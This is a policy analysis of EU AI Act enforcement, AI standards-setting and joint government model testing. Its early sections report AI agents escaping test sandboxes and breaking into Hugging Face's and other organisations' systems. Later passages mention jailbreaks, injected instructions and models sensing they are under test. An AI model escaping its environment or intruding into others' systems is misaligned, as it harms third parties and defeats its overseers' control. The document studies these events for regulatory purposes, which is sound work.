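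In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious harm, the Commission doesn't have to follow the order of the list and can block a model from the market on a preliminary finding, before it opens proceedings. A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, and its investigative steps interrupt that period. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

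The 3% cap exceeds €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. The maximum fine on that revenue would be $10.5 billion if the Commission counted the whole group, although the cap would be based on turnover in the year before the decision. Actual fines can be far below the maximum. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, two years after opening proceedings. At that pace, a developer could release several generations of models before any decision.

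### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, shortly before the Commission gained these powers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the test without the safeguards used in its commercial products because it expected the models to stay inside an isolated software environment. According to Hardwareluxx, an agent found a previously unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages and used it to reach the internet. The agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for something to help them with the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

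*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) summarises the company's own August report. The agents obtained login credentials, moved through protected systems and downloaded private code, much of it within 13 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released carried out most of the attack. OpenAI also admitted that one of its teams had noticed by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, that models were reaching the open internet. It let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

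Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access they were not supposed to have. The models got in through weak passwords and services without a login, which required no new hacking technique.

Article 55 had bound both companies since August 2025, and both had signed the Code, but OpenAI still did not stop its evaluation in May. This is some evidence that duties do little without enforcement, though we can't tell from one company's mistake how many other mistakes they prevented.

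### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Companies have a serious argument that the AI Act does not apply to models still in research or development. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes these models from its whole scope, as well as from its definition of a general-purpose model. The argument could cover the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which was unreleased.

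Article 55 suggests otherwise, because it covers risks that stem from a model's development. Signatories of the Code also accept that they must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release. A company could reply that a voluntary code cannot widen a law, and that an unreleased model does not meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. The Commission would then have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol than over an unreleased model, if Sol was already on the EU market when it took part.

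Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a broader theory from people familiar with the case, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

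The difference matters a great deal for loss of control. Under the narrower theory, the Act applies only after a model has escaped and done harm in Europe, so the AI Office cannot demand a better sandbox beforehand. Under the broader theory, OpenAI's failure to act on its warnings in May could be a breach even if nobody had broken into Hugging Face. The broader theory fits Article 55 better and would prevent more harm, but the narrower one is probably easier to defend in court, since the exclusion for research is explicit and the damage is easy to show. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the Commission's own reading of the Act is not final.

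OpenAI could argue that a fine for the July break-in would be retroactive, because the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. The Commission would avoid that argument if it could show that inadequate risk assessment continued after that date.

### What the Commission has asked

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to officials on 31 July, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent information requests, which became public in early October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said the requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Security includes whether a company runs its models in environments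 they cannot break out of.

The requests had more than 30 recipients, some of them Chinese, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa. However, some of the questions concerned copyright.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

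Bloomberg's sources said in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January 2027. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The case was therefore still at the first of the five steps. Tension with the United States could slow the case, as President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

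### Forty people

In a June 2026 reply to the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Next Web counted 36 a month later, perhaps because it used a different date or way of counting. If the safety unit had to read the answers of all 30 or so companies, it would have little more than one person for each.

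The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. But it cannot demand a model's weights or fine anyone, and it depends on companies to give it access voluntarily. The EU, by contrast, can demand nearly complete access but may lack the people to use it. The panel of independent experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency help, and the Commission can hire outside evaluators. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess a frontier model. It cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, roughly four times the present unit's size.

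Headcount is only a rough measure. Ten people who can run a good cyber evaluation would be more useful for this purpose than fifty who can only check that a report is complete. But headcount does limit how many cases the office can pursue at once, and developers can estimate that limit.

### Checking what companies claim

Pour Demain, two other organisations and a group of researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to the European Council in November. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. In Uuk's summary, their main complaint is that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so they want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about, for example, the computing power they used or their evaluation results.

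Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, wants to go further. In an October debate, he proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory tests before AI systems reach the market (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). His party colleague Arba Kokalari, from Sweden, objected to the left demanding more regulation while European developers fall behind American and Chinese ones.

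The Commission has not accepted that it is too weak. Virkkunen has responded that enforcement has begun and that the requests have been sent. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner who spoke in the debate, said the EU wanted to advance work with other countries on evaluation and verification, and pointed to existing forums such as the G7 and the network of AI safety institutes.

The problems raised in the letter and in Voss's proposal need different remedies. The Commission already has the legal power to verify almost anything about a model that the Act covers, so addressing the letter's concerns mainly requires more staff and a decision to use them. Compulsory pre-release tests by an outside body would require a new law, and inspections outside Europe would require a treaty. More staff would help sooner, but would not close the gap for unreleased models if the courts side with the companies.

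Strict enforcement could also discourage companies from looking hard for their own incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic are facing proceedings after disclosing theirs. Anthropic found its three cases only because it searched through old test runs. The Commission could limit this effect by treating concealment as much worse than the incident itself and by reducing fines for companies that report early.

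### Signs of a change in conduct

The evidence up to early December 2026 is mixed, and most of it has more than one explanation.

| What happened | How to read it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before going public | Encouraging, although both were about to publish anyway |
| OpenAI began to strengthen its monitoring of models in development | The kind of change that lowers risk everywhere, but the embarrassment of July would explain it without the EU |
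| Both companies answered the November questions | They respect the procedure; this doesn't show that their models are safer |
| The AI Office found their voluntary documents insufficient | They gave less than the office wanted until it made formal requests |
| OpenAI filed no formal report on a further security incident, known as RubyGems | A bad sign, although the law is unclear on how serious an incident must be |
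| 20 of 39 public summaries of training content were missing in August | Many providers ignored one of the easiest duties to check |

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reported the RubyGems case after a Commission spokesperson confirmed it. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, although OpenAI had not formally reported it. But an office that learns of incidents through informal contact depends on the company's goodwill. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

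Stronger evidence would be a change that a company made only because of the EU. For example, a company might delay a release worldwide because the AI Office had found a fault, or rebuild its sandboxes after an inspection. The replies of 24 November may already describe such changes. The Commission could ask each company when it decided on them, then use its right of access to check that the changes work.

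## Writing technical standards that other countries adopt

A technical standard is an agreed description of how to make, measure or manage something. Most standards are voluntary, but companies often follow them because customers, insurers and certifiers ask for them. The EU can use standards to influence countries that would never copy the AI Act, because their governments may still let national standards bodies adopt a European text on how to test an AI system or keep its logs.

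Within the EU, the Act also depends on harmonised standards, which are supposed to supply the method for carrying out duties because the Act gives providers of high-risk systems little detail on how to do so. CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set up the joint committee JTC 21 for this work in 2021. The committee both adopts international standards and writes European ones, according to CEN-CENELEC, and Denmark's standards body runs its secretariat.

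### From a request to legal effect

The European Commission set out most of the procedure in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025. It has six steps:

1. The Commission sends a request. Its first request for AI standards, M/593, dates from 2023, and it issued an amended version, M/613, in 2025 to match the final AI Act. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements).
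2. JTC 21 drafts the text. National standards bodies appoint the experts. Commission officials attend meetings and explain the law, but they do not write the standard or vote on it.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry, during which anyone can send comments.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote, in which large countries count for more than small ones.
5. The Commission reviews the result. It checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements, leaves no room for arbitrary choices and contains tests that other people can reproduce.
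6. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

The presumption moves the burden of proof to the authority, which must show that such a provider has broken the law, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ on standards. A standard that has not been cited has no such effect, whatever its quality. Adam Leon Smith, who edits standards for JTC 21, points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards bodies could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong".

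Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after the Commission cites it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. If the standards bodies deliver nothing usable, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if finished standards proved inadequate.

### One country, one vote

SC 42 is the AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two worldwide standards organisations. Its members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. The EU has no vote, but many of its member states do, including Germany and France. The United States and China have one each. A text passes its final ballot if two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

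Suppose 36 countries vote on a draft standard and 18 of them are European. The draft needs 24 votes in favour, so the Europeans would need six more even if they all agreed. Ten votes against are enough to block it. The Europeans could therefore easily block a draft they disliked, but ten other countries could also block a draft the Europeans supported.

Working groups settle most of a standard's content by consensus long before the ballot, so a country with three experts who bring a draft to every meeting will usually achieve more than one that only votes. The EU pays for some of this work through its StandICT programme, which has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts across all of information technology, or about €7,800 each. That covers a few trips and some working time, whereas a large technology company can employ people to work on standards full time.

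The Vienna Agreement of 1991, between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, between IEC and CENELEC, are meant to keep the international and European bodies from writing the same standard twice. Under both, the two sides can develop one text and vote on it in parallel. Either side can lead under the Vienna Agreement, while the Frankfurt Agreement normally gives IEC the first chance to take on a new project. Neither agreement requires the European bodies to accept an international text that does not fit EU law.

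### Adopt, write or export

The EU has three options for each subject.

| Option | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt an international standard | ISO/IEC 22989, on AI terminology | Companies abroad may already use it | It may not meet the AI Act's requirements |
| Write a European standard | EN 18286, on quality management | It fits the Act | Companies abroad may ignore it |
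| Take a European text to ISO and IEC | A version of EN 18286 without the references to EU law (hypothetical) | It could reach countries that reject the Act | Other members may remove what matters most |

JTC 21 has used the first two options at the same time. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reproduced the committee's work list from September 2024. The list included international terminology standards the committee had already adopted, joint projects on logging and transparency that ISO led, and purely European projects on risk management, cybersecurity and bias. The committee's stated policy was to start from international work wherever possible, to limit divergence and save time.

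Taking a European standard to ISO and IEC makes sense if negotiations there don't weaken it too much. Suppose the European standard would prevent 10% of a certain kind of incident at companies that use it, but only a fifth of companies outside the EU would use it. It would then prevent 2% of those incidents abroad. If a weaker international version would prevent only 4% at companies that use it, but three fifths of companies abroad would use it, it would prevent 2.4%. If negotiations weakened it further, from 4% to 3%, it would prevent 1.8%, and the EU would have done better to keep its own text. The EU can also keep the strict version at home and promote the weaker one abroad, but companies would then have two standards to follow.

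The EU loses little by adopting existing standards for terminology and measuring accuracy. The case for a European standard is stronger where the standard must set out which harms count and how much harm is acceptable.

### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning those of the organisation. ISO/IEC 23894 applies this approach to AI. The AI Act instead defines risk as product safety law usually does, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and its rules for high-risk systems concern harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

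Suppose a company's recruitment software wrongly rejects 100 disabled applicants a year. Fixing it would cost €200,000, and the company expects to lose only €50,000 through compensation and unhappy customers. If its objectives are purely commercial, the company could follow ISO 31000 and still leave the fault alone. The AI Act, however, requires the software's provider to begin its risk assessment with the harm to the applicants.

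The gap would be much larger for a frontier model. Suppose a release would earn €200 million in profit but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident causing €1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is €1 billion. But a company worth €50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most €50 million, and the release looks profitable to its shareholders.

This contrast is accurate for ISO 31000 but not for ISO as a whole. ISO 31000 lets each company decide whether to make other people's safety one of its objectives. But ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk in almost the same words as the AI Act. Its definition of harm covers injury and damage to property or the environment, but not discrimination. Europeans could therefore have asked SC 42 to build on ISO's product safety tradition and add fundamental rights. They would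 have had a precedent for the definition of risk, but getting rights included would probably have been hard, because SC 42's members disagree much more about rights than about injuries.

### The refusal of 2024

ETUC's newsletter reports that JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context. The committee also began European projects on quality management and conformity assessment.

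An international candidate for the quality management standard already existed in ISO/IEC 42001, which companies use to certify that they manage AI in an orderly way. The Commission ruled it out after finding that its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system differed fundamentally from the Act's. Slides by the British standards body BSI (2026) give a more concrete reason. Article 17 of the Act requires a strategy for complying with the law, including conformity assessment, and neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the older quality standard ISO 9001 supplies one.

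The evidence is mixed on whether purely European standards take longer because they start from scratch. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the European draft on quality management had reached public enquiry before the joint standard on logging. But the European standard on risk management, which JTC 21 developed alone, had not reached the Official Journal by early December 2026.

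### Missed dates and emergency measures

The standards were due by April 2025 under the first request. In February 2025 a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and the scope of each. JTC 21 missed the deadline. In the omnibus, the European Union (2026) cited the delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected, and postponed the high-risk duties partly to give the committee time.

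CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures of October 2025. The two organisations asked JTC 21 to let a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive each draft for final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, the standard would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards by the last quarter of 2026.

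Some of the committee's experts objected to the measures, which left most of the experts commenting on texts that a few colleagues had finished. A serious fault found during the enquiry could also remain in the published standard until its revision. The defence is that the enquiry stayed open to everyone and that the Commission could still refuse to cite a bad text. Whether the measures were worthwhile depends on how soon the next versions appear, because faults meant to be temporary could last for years if those versions take as long as the first ones.

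EN 18286, the standard on quality management, was the first to finish. Its dates are confusing because sources count different events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Draft released for public enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 23 July 2026 | BSI publishes the British version |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announce that the standard is out |
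| 14 October 2026 | The standard applies as a harmonised standard after citation in the Official Journal |

The date of the vote comes from CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and is consistent with CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, which puts the approval in June. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) confirms the publication. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the citation came through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

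Some July announcements were premature. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described the standard as providing a presumption of conformity, which it would not do for nearly three more months.

As of early December 2026, EN 18286 seems to be the only standard the Commission has cited for the AI Act. The Commission cited it about three months after it was adopted. If the remaining standards were ready at the end of December and took as long to cite, the Commission could cite them around the start of April 2027, eight months before the first high-risk duties apply. That is enough time for a large provider but tight for a small one, and if a draft failed the Commission's review, the delay would use up much of that time.

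EN 18286 has already spread beyond the EU in a formal sense. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) states on the cover of the draft that members of CEN and CENELEC must follow common rules on giving a European standard national status. The members include bodies from Britain, Switzerland, Norway and Turkey, so a European standard can easily enter catalogues outside the EU. But no British law requires companies to follow the British version, and most companies that buy it probably want to sell in the EU, so its publication in Britain is not yet a Brussels effect.

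### The trade rule that favours international standards

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules push the EU towards adopting international standards. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments that regulate products to base their rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as protecting health or safety. A code attached to the agreement has a similar provision for standards bodies that write voluntary standards.

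The EU lost a case under this rule in 2002, when Peru challenged an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species found mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed other species to be sold as sardines with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines", and the EU could not justify ignoring the standard.

A country that challenged EN 18286 could argue that the EU ignored a usable international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The EU would respond that ISO/IEC 42001 does not do what Article 17 requires, and the Commission's assessment would support this. The EU would find it harder to defend a European standard for, say, measuring the accuracy of image recognition if its only objection to the international one was that Europeans had not written it. Commission officials who prefer a European standard should therefore write down what the international one lacks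 before work begins.

It isn't clear how far the agreement applies to AI. It covers goods, so it applies to a medical scanner with AI inside, but perhaps not to an online chatbot. The WTO's appeals body has also lacked a quorum since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. In practice, the rule mostly gives trading partners an argument to use against the EU in talks.

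### What American and Chinese participants want

The United States generally favours voluntary, industry-led standards. NIST, the American government's standards institute, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and promotes international standards compatible with it. If SC 42 takes a similar approach, an American company can use one set of procedures nearly everywhere. The US government also wants to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and oppose regulation it considers burdensome, as its 2025 AI Action Plan states.

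The private American National Standards Institute, not NIST, casts the United States' vote in SC 42, and it also runs the committee's secretariat. American companies can also take part through their European employees, who can join European delegations. JTC 21's 2024 work list names an IBM employee in Germany and a Microsoft employee in Britain as the editors of the two SC 42 standards on terminology and machine learning. Counting national votes therefore understates the influence of large American companies.

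China's government is more directly involved. At a press conference on 24 November 2026, its market regulator said the EU had adopted a China-led international standard on data quality for AI, according to *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The regulator also said it had published translations of 15 national AI standards, some into English and Lao, and planned to adapt another 78 for international use.

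The European adoption was less of an achievement than this suggests. The standard belongs to the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality. By September 2024, JTC 21 had voted to adopt that series directly, under its ordinary policy of reusing international work. The regulator described the standard as an important technical basis for assessing conformity with European requirements, but adoption alone gives no presumption of conformity.

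A standard isn't bad for safety just because a Chinese expert led the work on it. How well a procedure finds errors in training data doesn't depend on the lead expert's nationality. The EU has more reason to worry about Chinese, American and European experts no longer working on the same texts. If that happened, each side would measure its systems in its own way, making it harder to compare safety claims or check them under a future agreement.

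### How standards could lower risk, and how they fail

Two developers can describe equally dangerous models in very different ways. Suppose each has a model that succeeds in a difficult cyberattack on 10% of attempts. One developer reports a success rate of 10%, while the other gives its model ten attempts and counts a success if any of them works, which raises the rate to about 65% if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.9^10). A regulator who compared the two reports would conclude that the second model was far more dangerous. A standard that fixed the number of attempts, the tools available and the way to report the result would remove this confusion in any country that used it.

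Standards also make compliance cheaper. Instead of paying lawyers €50,000 to work out what Article 17 means, a small company can buy the standard and follow it. This lowers risk only if the company would otherwise have ignored the requirement or spends part of the savings on better testing.

However, some fear that companies write the rules for themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standards work. The Commission replied that, according to a 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

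That answer is weak evidence, because the Commission also said it held no official statistics on whom the experts represent. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" expert may be a consultant whose clients include technology companies, and outsiders can't check. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked for more openness in the process on 27 November 2026. Publishing experts' employers and consultants' clients would take little effort and would at least show whether the complaint is right.

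Other groups have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives these two, ETUC and an environmental coalition about €4.2 million a year in total, but that has to cover standards on every subject. Companies also have knowledge that the committee needs, and a standard on logging written by people who have never run a large AI system would probably be useless.

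Delays in setting standards do more harm in AI than in most fields. The Commission sent its first request for AI standards in 2023 and cited the first standard in October 2026. A standard for lifts can still be useful after such a delay because lifts change slowly, but a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could be obsolete before the vote.

Management standards are particularly prone to box-ticking. EN 18286, for example, requires a company to define, carry out and maintain a quality management system. An auditor can confirm that the company has assigned responsibilities, kept records and followed its procedures, but the product may still be unsafe because the procedures tested for the wrong things. Standards that set a measurable result for the product are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but they require experts to agree on what to measure, and experts don't yet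 agree on this for many of the harms that the AI Act covers.

### Frontier models

All the standards in the Commission's current request concern high-risk systems. They may make those systems safer, but they do little about engineered pathogens or a model that escapes its developer's control. EN 18286, for example, would not have made OpenAI act on its warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

The European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) says that a harmonised standard can also give a presumption of conformity with the duties on general-purpose AI models, including those with systemic risk. For now, providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply, but following it doesn't give them that presumption.

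Existing standards cover only parts of the problem. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 can show that a frontier developer manages AI in an orderly way, but the standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities. In 2024 SC 42 was considering a project on the risks of generative AI, a category that runs from image generators to the most capable models. ETSI, the third European standards body, has published a cybersecurity standard for AI, EN 304 223, which grew out of a British government code. The standard helps protect against theft and tampering. It also shows that a government outside the EU can get its text into a European standard if it offers a good draft early.

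The EU could begin with subjects that change slowly and matter everywhere: how to protect model weights, what an incident report should contain, and how to describe the conditions of a dangerous-capability test. SC 42 would be a sensible place for these, since a common format helps even countries that disagree about regulation. The acceptable level of danger should be decided elsewhere, because it changes with each generation of models and is a political decision that a committee of company experts has no mandate to make.

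A weak harmonised standard for frontier models could be worse than none. Today a developer that departs from the Code has to convince the AI Office that its own method is adequate. If the Commission cited a lenient standard, a developer could follow it, and the AI Office, which is already short of staff, would have to prove that the developer had still broken the law.

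## Testing models and sharing incident reports with other governments

Government institutes can run a test together within weeks, while standards committees take years to agree on one. A network of these institutes has run joint tests since November 2024. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office represents the EU, and France also has its own seat. China and India have similar institutes but are not members.

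In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety", a word the American institute had already dropped from its own name. The new name fairly describes the network, which works on how to test models and has no power to approve or block them.

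### Three joint tests

The first exercise, in autumn 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested it on the same school maths problems but got scores that differed by more than five percentage points. They compared code and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on answer length. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2% (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024).

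On a reading test, the same model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States, where the testers had spent more time refining their instructions. None of the testers had made a mistake, but if the test had measured a dangerous ability and an agreement had set the limit at 80, the model would have exceeded the limit only in the American test.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages for five kinds of harm, using over 6,000 newly translated prompts. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. An AI model that graded the same answers disagreed with the reviewers on 18.9%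 of the Japanese ones. AI graders often passed answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. In one part, agents faced tasks in nine languages involving fraud and leaks of private information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. These rates reflect more than danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. In Farsi, one model resisted malicious instructions hidden in its material better than it did in English, probably because it was worse at following instructions in Farsi. The Canadian team expects the model to become less safe in Farsi as it improves.

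The AI Office helped to run the other part, on cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). With Britain and Australia, it gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles. Removing a single tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Raising the randomness setting from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier puzzles by 39%, but affected the other much less. The teams also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. In one puzzle, a wrong file name in the instructions caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults like these make a model look less capable than it is, and it is more dangerous for a regulator to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them.

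The two multilingual safety tests covered only two of the EU's 24 official languages, English and French. The AI Office could fill this gap fairly cheaply by recruiting reviewers who speak languages such as German, Polish and Romanian.

### Accepting another institute's result

If the AI Office could rely on a British test of a model's hacking ability, its small staff could work on something else. The two institutes would first have to agree on several points:

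- Which version of the model the result covers, whether the safeguards were on, and which later changes make a new test necessary.
- How hard the testers must try to bring out the model's abilities, including the number of attempts, the tools and the time spent on instructions.
- Who grades the answers, and how to report the uncertainty.
- Which records the second institute can inspect, so that it can find faults like the wrong file name.
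- What skills, independence and access to the model the testers need.

At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the network presented its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers the choice of benchmarks, comparable settings, ways to bring out a model's abilities, and logs. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) adds that Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about weapons. Institutes that wanted to check each other's weapons tests would therefore need a secure way to share this material.

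Chemicals regulation offers a useful precedent. Since 1981, OECD countries have accepted each other's laboratory data on chemicals if the laboratories follow common methods and quality rules, but each government decides for itself whether to allow a chemical. The AI Office could likewise accept a British measurement and apply its own criteria, so the two sides would not need to agree on how much risk is acceptable. This would be harder for AI because developers keep changing their models and a model may detect that it is being tested. Seah and colleagues found a few agents that seemed aware of being in a simulation.

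### A tester that can also impose fines

Most institutes in the network depend on developers' goodwill. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the American and British institutes test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. In September, though, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give Britain its Mythos 5.1 model. The Trump administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a *Telegraph* report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British institute is now testing recent models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

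The AI Office can demand access, but only to models that fall under the AI Act. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and if a model isn't on the EU market, the AI Office may have no more access to it than the British did.

The AI Office's power to fine could also make companies less open. A developer that shows the British institute a weakness gets help fixing it, whereas the same disclosure to the AI Office could be used as evidence against the developer. Nobody has measured how much companies hold back for this reason. The AI Office could reduce the problem by having a separate team run voluntary tests and pass findings to enforcement staff only if there is a serious danger. This would be expensive for the Office's small safety unit. France's institute could run the tests instead, since it doesn't enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

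The AI Office is also limited in what it can pass on. Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information that companies hand over. It lets the Commission share such information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, but only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU. It isn't clear that the British or Canadian institute would qualify even with such an arrangement, because neither is a regulator. The article still allows warnings, which need not contain trade secrets.

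### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Under the Code of Practice, the deadline for a developer's first report depends on the type of harm. The period starts when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. California's SB 53 uses narrower definitions.

| Harm | EU Code of Practice | California |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic |
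| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | 15 days, if the theft of weights or a loss of control causes death or injury, or the harm is catastrophic |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from one of the causes the law lists |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, if a listed cause leads to injury or the harm is catastrophic |

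In California, "catastrophic" means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. If a reportable incident poses an imminent danger to life, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's law will set a general deadline of 72 hours.

California is stricter than the Code on one point relevant to loss of control. Even if no harm has followed, developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls outside a test, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Code sets no deadline for reporting such cases. Under the Code, near misses are details to include when reporting an actual incident, so a developer could legally not report a model that almost escaped.

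*EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, adds that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The Act's definition doesn't explicitly mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company could argue that a breach that harmed nobody isn't a serious incident, regardless of the Code's reporting deadline.

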